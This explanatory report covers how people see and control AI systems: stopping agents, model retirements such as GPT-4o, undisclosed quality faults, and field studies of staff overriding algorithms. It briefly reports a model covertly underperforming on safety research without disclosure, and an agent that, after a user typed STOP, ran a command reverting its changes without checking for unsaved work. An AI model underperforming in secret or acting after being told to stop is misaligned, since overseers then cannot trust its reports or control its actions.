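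People need to be able to stop an agent. In Yan's 30 cases, people's attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight and failed in another eight. One person typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then ran a command to reverse its changes, without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. After a stop, the agent should do nothing more, including tidying up, and the screen should list which actions finished and which did not. In another case, a program reported an error although the change had gone through, and trying again created duplicate work.

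An undo button should show what it will restore and to what time, because restoring a conversation is different from restoring files, and neither can recall an email. When some Codex Desktop users resumed an interrupted task, they saw an old point in its history, although their later work was still on the disk, so they risked doing that work again. The cause was a usage figure stored as a decimal, 82.0, which one part of the program couldn't read. The project's fix prevented new cases but didn't repair histories already stuck, so users had to edit the saved files by hand.

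The record of an agent's actions should come from the software that carries them out, because the agent's own report may be unreliable. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The record should list unusual or irreversible actions first and leave the rest one click away, since both the newcomers and the Claude Code developers had trouble with too much detail.

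For the shop manager's agent, the four displays might read as follows.

| Display | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may delete these 12 pages from the Returns folder. The software blocks all other deletions and keeps copies for 30 days. |
| Stop | Stopped at 14:05. The agent deleted 8 pages and left 4. It sent 120 of 300 emails, and the other 180 will not go out. |
| Undo | This restores the 8 pages as they were at 14:00. It does not recall the 120 emails. |
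| Record | Check this first: the agent deleted "Warranty claims", which someone edited yesterday. Open the full list of 128 actions. |

If the agent asked before every action, the manager would get 312 requests and would probably stop reading them well before the end. He can let the agent delete the pages and check the list afterwards, because the software keeps copies. He can't take back the emails, so he should approve the wording and the list of customers before the agent sends any.

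## What happens when a company changes an AI product and users cannot see or undo the change?

Some users protest, cancel or build a substitute, and companies sometimes give in, but most users keep whatever the update gave them. Users are in the weakest position when they can't confirm that anything changed, because they have nothing definite to object to. The best-documented cases are a ChatGPT model that OpenAI replaced, faults that made Anthropic's Claude worse for weeks, and AI features added to phones through updates. The evidence comes mainly from social media posts and the companies' own statements, and it includes many complaints but few measurements of frustration.

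### The model that OpenAI withdrew twice

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people objected within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

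That option gave people less control than it seemed to. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice. The company said it had earlier restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that losing the model "will feel frustrating for some users".

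The 0.1% figure probably understates the demand. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could open the model menu. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were building their own substitutes before the deadline. Others moved to newer models, which didn't always last either. OpenAI had presented GPT-5.1 as one of the models that addressed GPT-4o users' complaints, but retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

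### Did people miss the model or the choice?

Users who protested the loss of GPT-4o described losing both a companion and a tool they relied on, and their posts don't clearly separate the two. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who ran a creative business, called the sudden loss a huge blow.

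Lai then searched the posts for words about losing a choice. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with milder wording or none. Grief was about equally common in both groups (13% and 14%). This fits reactance, the urge to regain a lost freedom, and suggests that losing the choice affected people's demands more than their grief.

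But 31 posts is very few, and the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Someone who complains that a company "forced" a change on them is also already close to talking about rights. Many comments mix the two motives. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments, classes one comment as attachment because the writer mourns a lost bond, but the comment ends, "Please let us choose the earlier model again."

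Wu's later study covers 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. The table shows the most relevant demands as shares of the 27,560 posts that made at least one demand. A post could make more than one, and the right-hand column is an interpretation.

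| What people asked for | Share of posts | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46.3% | Partly visibility |
| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42.1% | Control |
| Stop altering how the model behaves | 20.8% | Control |
| Let users decide which model they use | 19.8% | Control |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 11.6% | Both |
| Preserve old versions or let people run them | 3.5% | Control |

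The most common demand was for an account of what OpenAI had done, so people wanted more than their old model back. However, that category also includes demands that OpenAI accept blame, which are not about visibility. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts. Wu compared its sorting of the reasons with a human reader's on 200 posts and found moderate to good agreement, but has not yet checked its sorting of the demands in the table.

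Users may also have been wrong about what changed. Many called the newer models "cold", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and rejected it. Ordinary users could not have checked this themselves after February, because ChatGPT no longer offered the old model for comparison.

### When Replika's companions turned cold

Users had less warning and reacted more strongly in an earlier case involving Replika, an app whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic role play worldwide without telling users. Chatbots that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

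*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after an update to the Replika app. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts containing "refund" rose from 3 to 321, and posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. The same weeks of the previous year showed no comparable shift towards negative posts.

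The researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. One score averaged how disappointed and how frustrated they expected to be, and Replika scored 75 out of 100, the same as their favourite app. On a separate score for mourning, Replika scored 64, higher than anything else on the list except a pet. Losing an AI companion therefore seems to frustrate people about as much as losing a favourite app, but to cause more grief.

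In another experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100 when they could not return to the old version and 39 when the company let them. This difference doesn't show that people valued the choice itself, since returning would also restore the companion they preferred. When the imagined update changed nothing, offering the option to return raised mourning from 8 to 16. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the offer made people wonder what the company had secretly changed.

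### Faults that users noticed first

OpenAI and Luka made changes that nobody could miss. In August 2025, by contrast, some Claude users reported worse answers and had no way to prove it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* later confirmed that they were right and described three overlapping faults:

- **Wrong servers:** from 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
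- **Stray characters:** from 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes made models choose very unlikely text, such as a Thai word in an English answer.
- **Lost words:** also from 25 August, new code exposed a fault that could drop the likeliest next word from consideration.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. The system tended to keep sending a person's follow-up messages to the same server, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing.

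Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. When users report a faulty answer with the thumbs-down button, engineers can examine it. The company also said that it never lowers quality because of high demand or the time of day, but users can't check this themselves.

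### A worse model or bad luck?

Suppose a model gets 90% of a user's tasks right, and then a fault cuts this to 80%. In 20 tasks, the user should expect four failures instead of two. But the model without the fault would also fail at least four times in 13% of 20-task runs, and the faulty one would fail no more than twice in 21% of them. If 1,000 people each gave 20 tasks to an unchanged model, about 130 would see at least twice the usual number of failures and could honestly report that it had got worse.

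To be reasonably sure, she would have to compare a longer run of tasks from before the change with an equally long run from after it. A standard approximation gives the length of each run:

tasks in each run = 7.85 × [p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the success rate before the change and q is the rate after it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

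| Success rate falls from 90% to | Tasks needed in each run | Time for each run at five tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59 | 12 days |
| 80% | 196 | 39 days |
| 87% | 1,770 | Almost a year |

A fault that affects a minority of requests can look like the bottom row from outside the company. If misrouted requests succeed 70% of the time and the rest 90%, then in an hour when 16% of requests are misrouted, the average success rate is (0.84 × 90%) + (0.16 × 70%), or about 87%. A user whose messages keep going to the wrong server is in the top row, but she still needs 59 scored tasks from before the fault, when she had no reason to score them. Those tasks must also be as hard as the ones she scores during the fault.

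An operator is better placed to notice a change. If the kitchen shop already checked and recorded 100 chatbot drafts a day, it could detect a fall to 80% about two days after the fall began.

### More complaints, with different causes

In April 2026, Anthropic again confirmed users' reports of a decline in quality, this time in Claude Code and two related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes, which differed in how much users could see and undo.

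| Change | What users could see | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, 4 March to 7 April | A message explaining the change | Raise it again in the settings |
| Kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's break, 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive work | Start a new session, if they had known |
| Told the model to keep its text short, 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | Report the problem |

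When users can't see what has changed, they may be unable to use the control they have. The deletion fault, for example, lasted only for the rest of a session, so restarting would have cleared it, but nobody outside Anthropic knew that. Anthropic itself took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal tests before a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

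*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation into programmers' reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had got worse. The team found no single large cause. It did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse and that a bug made answers switch language mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when Codex summarised a long conversation several times to save space, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. Some users may therefore have seen a real decline that came partly from how they were using the tool.

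Users may leave an AI product because they believe it has become worse, whether or not it has. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) describes a poll by the website Android Authority with more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% said that Google's Gemini had become worse in recent months, and just under 20% said it hadn't. One reader called it "just frustrating" and preferred to use a rival on the same phone. People with a grievance are more likely to vote in such a poll, and the votes can't show whether Gemini changed.

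### AI that arrives with an update

An update can also add AI to something people already own. In *How to wipe AI from your life*, Schulz (2026) describes a woman he calls Colette, whose iPhone installed Apple's iOS 27.2 overnight. She woke to poor summaries of her text messages, suggested replies and American public holidays in her calendar, and said, "I want them gone."

She could see exactly what had changed and undo some of it. But the controls are under Screen Time, then Content & Privacy Restrictions, then Intelligence & Siri, where few people would look. She could have turned off automatic updates beforehand, at the risk of missing security fixes. Users cannot turn off Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Adding "-AI" to a search removes most of them, but users have to type it every time.

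Schulz's article is an opinion piece and gives no figure for how many iPhone owners share Colette's view. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, also tells readers that they can disable some of the large technology companies' AI features but can't avoid others.

Mozilla, by contrast, lets people turn off AI features in its Firefox browser. Users had protested after its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, talked about bringing AI into Firefox, even though the features were optional. *Thin Line* (Quabeck, 2026) notes that Firefox 148 then added a setting called "Block AI enhancements". It covers future AI features as well as current ones, so people don't have to search the settings again after each update. They can also switch off features one at a time. Reece (2026), who runs a blogging service with a single AI checkbox, finds Firefox's version more complicated.

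*Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026) reports that "almost nobody used" the option to turn AI off. Over several months, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. Users were more likely to reject features that felt like generative AI, while most found translation useful.

Those figures measure use of the switch, which may not be what the protest was about. People who never use the switch can still like knowing it is there, as the unused stop button in the noise experiment suggests. Some of the angriest users may also have left before it was added. In a browser with 100 million users, 1% would be a million people.

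### What the remedies let people see and do

Companies have responded to complaints with several kinds of remedy, and most solve only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it lets people see | What it lets people do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model menu | Which model they picked | Return to an older model | The company can still switch or retire models |
| Personality settings | Which style is active | Adjust warmth, enthusiasm and tone | They don't bring back an old model |
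| Fixed version for developers | The version's date | Keep a product on one version | Faults in the company's servers |
| Published system prompt | The model's standing instructions | Nothing directly | The effect of each instruction |
| Change notes | What the company says it changed | Prepare, or know what to test | Faults the company hasn't found |
| Off switch | Whether the feature is on | Stop using it | Any way to improve it |

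Operators usually have more ways to see or undo a change than ordinary users. Organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu accounts can turn on some older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Developers can request a dated version of a model, which stays the same until OpenAI retires it. If a kitchen shop's chatbot runs on a dated version, the manager can test a newer model on old refund questions before customers use it.

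Even developers could not keep the GPT-4o that people were campaigning for. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024, and OpenAI offered the later version that ChatGPT was using under a name that always pointed to the latest update. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to put the later improvements into a fixed version. When Wu wrote in August 2026, it had not done so and had withdrawn the version that kept updating. A fixed version also wouldn't have protected anyone from Anthropic's server faults, because the model itself had not changed.

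A published system prompt can help people understand why a chatbot's manner has changed. Anyone who read Anthropic's instruction to keep final answers to 100 words would have known why the answers were shorter. But they could hardly have predicted that the instruction would also harm the code the model wrote, since Anthropic's first tests didn't show this.

Change notes would have been more useful to many of the people in these cases, because dated entries let users compare their experience with the company's record. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates by date and include changes to tone. But a user can't tell from a note such as "improves response style" whether her usual request will still work. A few sample answers from before and after the update would be more informative.

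### Why companies limit the choice

Companies have reasonable arguments for offering fewer options, and in some cases the strongest is safety. OpenAI had to reverse an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and the company later said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. If a model harms the people most attached to it, they are the ones who will keep using it if it remains available, and the concern applies even if they are few. But safety can't explain why Replika's users got no warning, and when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in 2026, it said that better replacements existed and hardly anyone chose the model.

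OpenAI also argued that retiring old models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. Every extra option costs money to run and gives engineers another combination to test. Anthropic's routing fault could happen only because the company ran two kinds of server. The Codex team removed more than 60 internal switches to make faults easier to trace.

Figures on how few users change defaults partly support these arguments. If 0.1% of users choose an old model and 1% block AI in their browser, most people would lose little if companies dropped those options. But such figures can mislead, as a change to Claude Code shows. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because the higher setting sometimes made the program seem frozen. It announced the change, showed reminders at startup and put a selector on the screen. Most users kept the lower setting, yet Anthropic restored the higher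 default after users said they would rather start with the higher setting and lower it for simple tasks.

The people who complained may have been a minority, and Anthropic doesn't say how many complained. But people may keep a default because they like it, haven't noticed it or don't think it is worth the trouble of changing. Mozilla could find out which by showing half of its new users two equally prominent buttons, "Use AI features" and "Block AI features", and giving the other half the current default. If 30% of the first group blocked AI and only 1% of the second did, the second group's low rate would mostly reflect the effort of finding the switch.

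## Do organisations adopt AI more readily when the people running it can inspect and adjust it?

Sometimes they do, depending on what staff can see and change. Workers at a Japanese vending machine company followed an algorithm's advice slightly more often once it started from their own sales forecasts. Managers at the fashion chain Zara followed price recommendations more often after the screen compared their results with the previous year's. But staff at another fashion company overruled a simple algorithm more often than one they couldn't understand, and sales suffered.

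Most experiments on adjustable forecasts used volunteers who worked with a model for a few minutes. The people in these field studies had to use the tool for weeks or months, and their overrides affected real stock and prices. Their companies had already chosen the tools, so the results concern reliance and business performance, not the initial decision to adopt or frustration. Reliance still matters for adoption because a company gains little from a tool its staff ignore.

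### Advice that starts from the workers' own forecasts

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports a field experiment with a company that operates drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week an algorithm chose the products for every machine in an area, then used the week's sales to improve its next choice. The algorithm raised revenue in simulations. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), it did not do so in the field, because workers on average did not follow it.

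The company rewarded workers for higher sales, so they had a reason to take good advice. When they didn't take it, they mainly blamed the extra work, according to another summary of the experiment (HKUST, 2022). An explanation or an override button would not make it quicker to drive to a machine and swap the cans.

Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict how new products would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. If a worker expected a new tea to sell 40 cans a week, for example, the algorithm could begin near 40 and revise the figure as sales came in. This form of process control made workers slightly more willing to follow the algorithm's advice. The best performers had been especially likely to ignore the algorithm, but once it used workers' predictions, they were more likely than others to follow it.

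The workers may have followed the advice more often because they liked being consulted. But their forecasts also changed the advice, perhaps bringing it closer to what they would have done anyway. If so, they could follow it more often without trusting it more. The company could test these explanations by giving some workers advice that started from a colleague's forecast very similar to their own.

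Kawaguchi also found that workers avoided following the algorithm on the busiest machines and followed it mainly on those with volatile sales. They may have been trying the advice where a mistake would cost less, or where they were least sure of their own judgement.

### Managers who kept their old rule

Zara's country managers had plenty of control over its pricing system and could see more than most users of such tools, yet they often rejected its advice. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines how the managers set prices during clearance sales. Every week the system recommended a price for each category of clothes and forecast the revenue. A manager could enter a different price and see a new forecast.

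A 2008 pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and Zara expected managers to follow the system's price recommendations willingly, since their bonuses rose with revenue. In the winter 2010 sale, country managers accepted 61.0% of the recommendations where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries, where another company ran them. Both groups cut prices more than the system advised. The median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

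Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace this to managers' older rule of thumb, which was to divide the remaining stock by weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. Suppose a country has 300 coats, sells 25 a week at €60 and has eight weeks left. The coats would last 12 weeks, so the rule calls for a cut. But if clearing them all would require a price of €35, the cut would bring in €10,500, while selling 200 at €60 would bring in €12,000. The system was designed to maximise revenue, so it would recommend €60 over €35 even with 100 coats left over. Its screen still displayed stock and speed of sales prominently, and managers deviated from its recommendations more often when a category was going to take longer to sell out.

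Zara then changed the screen twice. From summer 2011, the screen showed each manager the sale's revenue as a share of what the original stock would have earned at full price. This change had no reliable effect. From summer 2012, the screen also showed the manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own shops.

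The two changes let managers see what the system was trying to achieve and whether they were doing better than last year. This is close to Lee and See's advice that designers show a machine's purpose and past performance. Neither change explained how the algorithm chose a price or gave managers any new power over it.

Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, although managers of Zara's own shops had helped to improve the screen and worked together at headquarters. Adherence rose most (15.3 points) among the franchise managers who had started with the lowest adherence, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had started with the highest. The researchers think the screen helped the managers who most needed it, but some of this change would happen anyway, because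 people with unusually low or high scores in one season tend to score closer to average in the next.

### The algorithm that staff thought they understood

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two algorithms at a large fashion company. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns the handbag brands Coach and Kate Spade. Employees called allocators decided how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions they got advice from a simple algorithm, and for the other half from a machine learning model that was much harder to interpret. They could overrule either.

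The simple algorithm took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. With made-up weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, a shop that sold 4, 6 and then 10 handbags would get:

forecast = (0.2 × 4) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.5 × 10) = 7.6 handbags

An allocator can see that last week's 10 dominates this figure. If she remembers hearing about a busload of tourists, she can decide that 10 was a fluke and send five bags. She may be right, but the algorithm gives her no way to check, and she could find a similar story for almost any number she disagreed with.

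In interviews, DeStefano and colleagues found evidence of what they call "overconfident troubleshooting": allocators rejected recommendations because they wrongly believed they understood the process behind them. Allocators accepted more of the opaque model's advice than the simple algorithm's. When they overruled the simple algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less, even where the two algorithms performed about equally well, according to Brown.

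The two models differed in more than interpretability. The opaque model used 16 weeks of sales and information about promotions and holidays, so allocators had good reason to take it more seriously than a three-week average. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The researchers think this reassured the allocators, who couldn't judge the model for themselves. A cleaner test would give two groups the same model, developed with the same help from colleagues, and show only one group how it worked.

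Seeing how a model works can lead people to correct it too little or too much. In the experiments on the prices of flats, people who saw a model's formula corrected its largest mistake too little, whereas the allocators intervened too much.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. The tools' results often differed from a doctor's first judgement without any explanation, which left the doctor less certain. Only one department consistently used the AI's results in its final judgements. Doctors there had worked out ways to question a result, such as comparing it with what they could see in the image. In the other two departments, doctors in practice decided without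 the tools.

A radiologist can't test whether her judgement is better than the AI's by sending half the patients home on its recommendation. But an allocator learns within weeks whether a shop ran out of handbags, so a company could have told her how her overrides turned out even if it never explained the model.

### When overruling the system pays

An override helps if the person has information that the system lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested this at an American retailer of car parts. The retailer's tool used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag slow-selling parts for removal from particular shops. The company's buyers could veto these removals, and they rejected more than half of them, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can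 Humans Excel?* (2021).

In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, some shops followed the buyers' vetoes while a random selection ignored them. Shops that followed the vetoes made 5.77% less profit, but for parts new to the market, the vetoes raised profit by more than 23%. New parts have little sales history for the tool to use, while buyers can ask their contacts at the manufacturers, who also supply the dealerships that do early repairs under warranty. The vetoes reduced profit overall because most parts were not new.

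*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment in which merchants at a spare parts chain could intervene at an earlier stage, by changing the demand forecasts that an algorithm used to set stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher than with full automation. The two experiments involved different decisions, so they don't prove that process control beats outcome control. The difference may be because a merchant who changes a forecast contributes what she knows about demand and leaves the calculation to the algorithm, whereas a veto replaces both the forecast and the calculation.

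Nearly all the benefit came from the products that had earned the most in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the gain and the top fifth for 97%, according to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. Some groups of low-earning products did worse when merchants could change the forecasts. The researchers estimate that allowing changes only to the top 30% of products would have produced a gain about 7% larger than allowing them everywhere. Merchants changed forecasts for about four in five established products, among both high and low earners, but they made larger changes for the high earners, perhaps because they had thought harder about those products.

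Zalando, a German online fashion shop, found a way to predict which of its managers' changes to an algorithm's prices would do harm. The algorithm sets discounts separately for each country, and category managers can lower a price further. The managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but they apply one discount in every country, even where demand differs. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which the company blocked some of these changes without telling the managers who had proposed them.

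The researchers ranked overrides by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. The first experiment lasted 15 days, covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked only overrides from the bottom half of the ranking. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked overrides regardless of rank. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had tried to discount.

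| Outcome | Blocking the overrides ranked lowest | Blocking all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 30% higher | 14% higher |
| Units sold | 65% lower | 39% lower |
| Revenue | 60% lower | 38% lower |
| Profit | 237% higher | No reliable change |

The 237% increase is large partly because the discounted products were earning so little that even a modest improvement was a large percentage. Two weeks may also be too short to measure the cost of unsold clothes. The second experiment's overall result combined two different effects. Blocking overrides from the top half of the ranking reduced profit, while blocking those from the bottom half appeared to raise it, though that increase could be due to chance.

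A company could use such a ranking to accept the better overrides and ask managers to reconsider the others. Huelden and colleagues did not test how managers would react, because nobody told the managers about the blocking. Staff at Zara or the vending machine company might stop making careful decisions if they discovered that headquarters was quietly discarding them. The car parts and Zalando experiments therefore show how overrides affect profit, but not whether the power to override makes staff more willing to work with the system.

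### How to tell knowledge from noise

An organisation can check whether people's changes contain information by comparing them with the system's errors. Kesavan and colleagues use a standard formula for this. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average, and covariance measures whether two sets of numbers move together:

variance of final errors = variance of the system's errors + variance of people's changes + 2 × covariance of errors and changes

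The error is the forecast minus actual demand. The covariance between people's changes and these errors is negative when they lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. Every change also adds some variance, so forecasts improve only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. At the spare parts chain, merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance and their knowledge removed 4,130, a net improvement of about 1,768.

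A simpler made-up case shows how much a person needs to know. A system's forecasts are ten units too high half the time and ten too low the other half, so the variance of its errors is 100. A merchant adjusts every forecast by the same amount, but sometimes in the wrong direction.

| How often she moves it the right way | Variance after changes of 8 units | Variance after changes of 2 units |
|---|---|---|
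| 60% of the time | 132 | 96 |
| 80% of the time | 68 | 80 |

If an expert adjusting a model's forecasts is right 60% of the time, changes of eight units make the forecasts worse and changes of two make them slightly better. To break even, she must be right 70% of the time with the larger changes but only 55% with the smaller ones. This helps explain why limiting the size of each change worked well in the laboratory, where people knew nothing that the model didn't. A limit would also hold back an expert who is right 80% of the time.

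*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) collected about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments improved the forecasts for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse. Lowering one usually helped, especially when the cut was large, so a company that capped every adjustment at the same size could block some of its most useful ones.

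Some overrides are worse than random because people repeat the same mistake. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes one such mistake, in which staff order less than the system proposes after a product has run out, and attributes it to "censorship bias". If a shop stocks 20 yoghurts and sells out by Wednesday, its records show 20 sales, although 35 customers may have wanted one. Someone who takes 20 as the demand will order too few and run out again.

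The same gap in the records can spoil an audit. A forecast of 35 would look 15 too high and the employee's 20 would look perfect, so the company should leave out weeks when the product ran out, or estimate the missing sales. Decisions about which products to keep are even harder to audit, because a part that a shop has removed has no sales to compare with. Acting on only a random selection of overrides, as the car parts retailer did, avoids this problem, provided that a wrong decision costs only money.

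An easier option is to ask staff why they adjust a forecast. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, recommends limiting adjustments and checking how they turned out. If staff also record their reason for each change, the company can compare reasons like "the supplier says a recall is coming" with ones like "this looks too high" and see which kind improves the forecasts. It can then add the information behind reasons that keep proving right to the system's data.

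People's own inconsistency is another source of noise. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices. Salespeople then saw their own model's price for a new order and could change theirs to match. This raised profits, as Huelden and colleagues note, even though each model was based only on the salesperson's own pricing. The models presumably helped by applying the salespeople's usual policies when they would have departed from them for no good reason.

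### Repairing the refund chatbot

The kitchen shop manager's chatbot produces sentences, so he has no column of forecasts to compare with sales, and he can get only partial guidance from the studies of stock and prices. If his operator's screen stored each conversation with the instructions in force at the time and the help pages the chatbot retrieved, he could repair the 60-day answer in six steps.

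1. **Read the record.** He opens a conversation in which the chatbot said 60 days and finds that it had retrieved an old page called "Returns and repairs".
2. **Check the cause.** In a test copy of the chatbot, he removes the page and asks the same question again, several times. The 60-day answers stop.
3. **Make the change.** He decides to correct the page instead of deleting it, because it also explains what to do with a broken appliance.
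4. **Test it on past cases.** He runs old questions through the test copy and compares the answers with the correct ones.
5. **Release it.** He sends one conversation in ten to the new version for a day, then switches everyone over and records the date and the reason.
6. **Keep a way back.** The screen saves the old page and the old instructions together, so he can restore both if something else breaks.

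The second step guards against the allocators' mistake. The record shows which pages the chatbot retrieved, but not which of them produced the answer. If a manager assumes that an old page in the list is to blame, he is making up an explanation much like the one about the tourists. He can test it by removing the page and asking the question again.

Testing on past cases catches faults that a repair introduces. The table shows three of the questions he might use.

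| Customer's question | Correct answer | If he deletes the page | If he changes 60 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return a grinder I bought 41 days ago? | No | Right | Right |
| My kettle arrived broken. What should I do? | Send a photo and get a free label | The chatbot doesn't know | Right |
| I ordered before the rule changed. How long do I have? | 60 days | Wrong | Wrong |

Both repairs fail the third customer, who bought under the old rule. The manager needs to add a sentence giving the date of the change and run the questions again. He probably would not have thought of this customer, but the question was in his records because a real person had once asked it.

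One run of each question isn't enough, because the chatbot's wording and sometimes its answer vary. If a fault appears in one answer out of ten, the chance of missing it is:

chance of missing the fault = 0.9 ^ number of runs

With ten runs, he would miss it 35% of the time, and he would need 29 to bring that below 5%. He can't do this by hand for every question, so he needs a tool that repeats the tests and shows him only the wrong answers.

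If he just added "never say 60 days" to the chatbot's instructions, it would give the wrong answer to anyone who ordered before the change, and it might not always follow the instruction. Because this figure matters so much, he could have the shop's software look up the order date and insert the correct deadline, leaving the chatbot to write the rest of the reply.

Going back to an earlier version only affects future answers. For past ones, he can search the record for everyone who received the wrong period and email them before they post anything. That email would have helped the customer with the coffee grinder more than any improvement to the chatbot.

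He can also use the record to judge his clerks' edits. Someone who doesn't know which version is which could compare 100 drafts with the replies the clerks sent, and sort the edits by whether they corrected a fact, introduced a mistake or changed only the style. If most corrections concern delivery dates, the chatbot probably lacks information the clerks have, and the shop should connect it to the delivery system. If most edits change "Hello" to "Hi", the clerks could save time by not making them, although they might still resent losing the option.

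All of this takes work, which was the Tokyo workers' main objection. A small shop that gets three refund questions a week may reasonably prefer a printed policy and a phone number to an AI system.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes visibility and control a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Two of its articles specify what the companies that develop these systems ("providers") must enable the organisations that use them ("deployers") to see and do.

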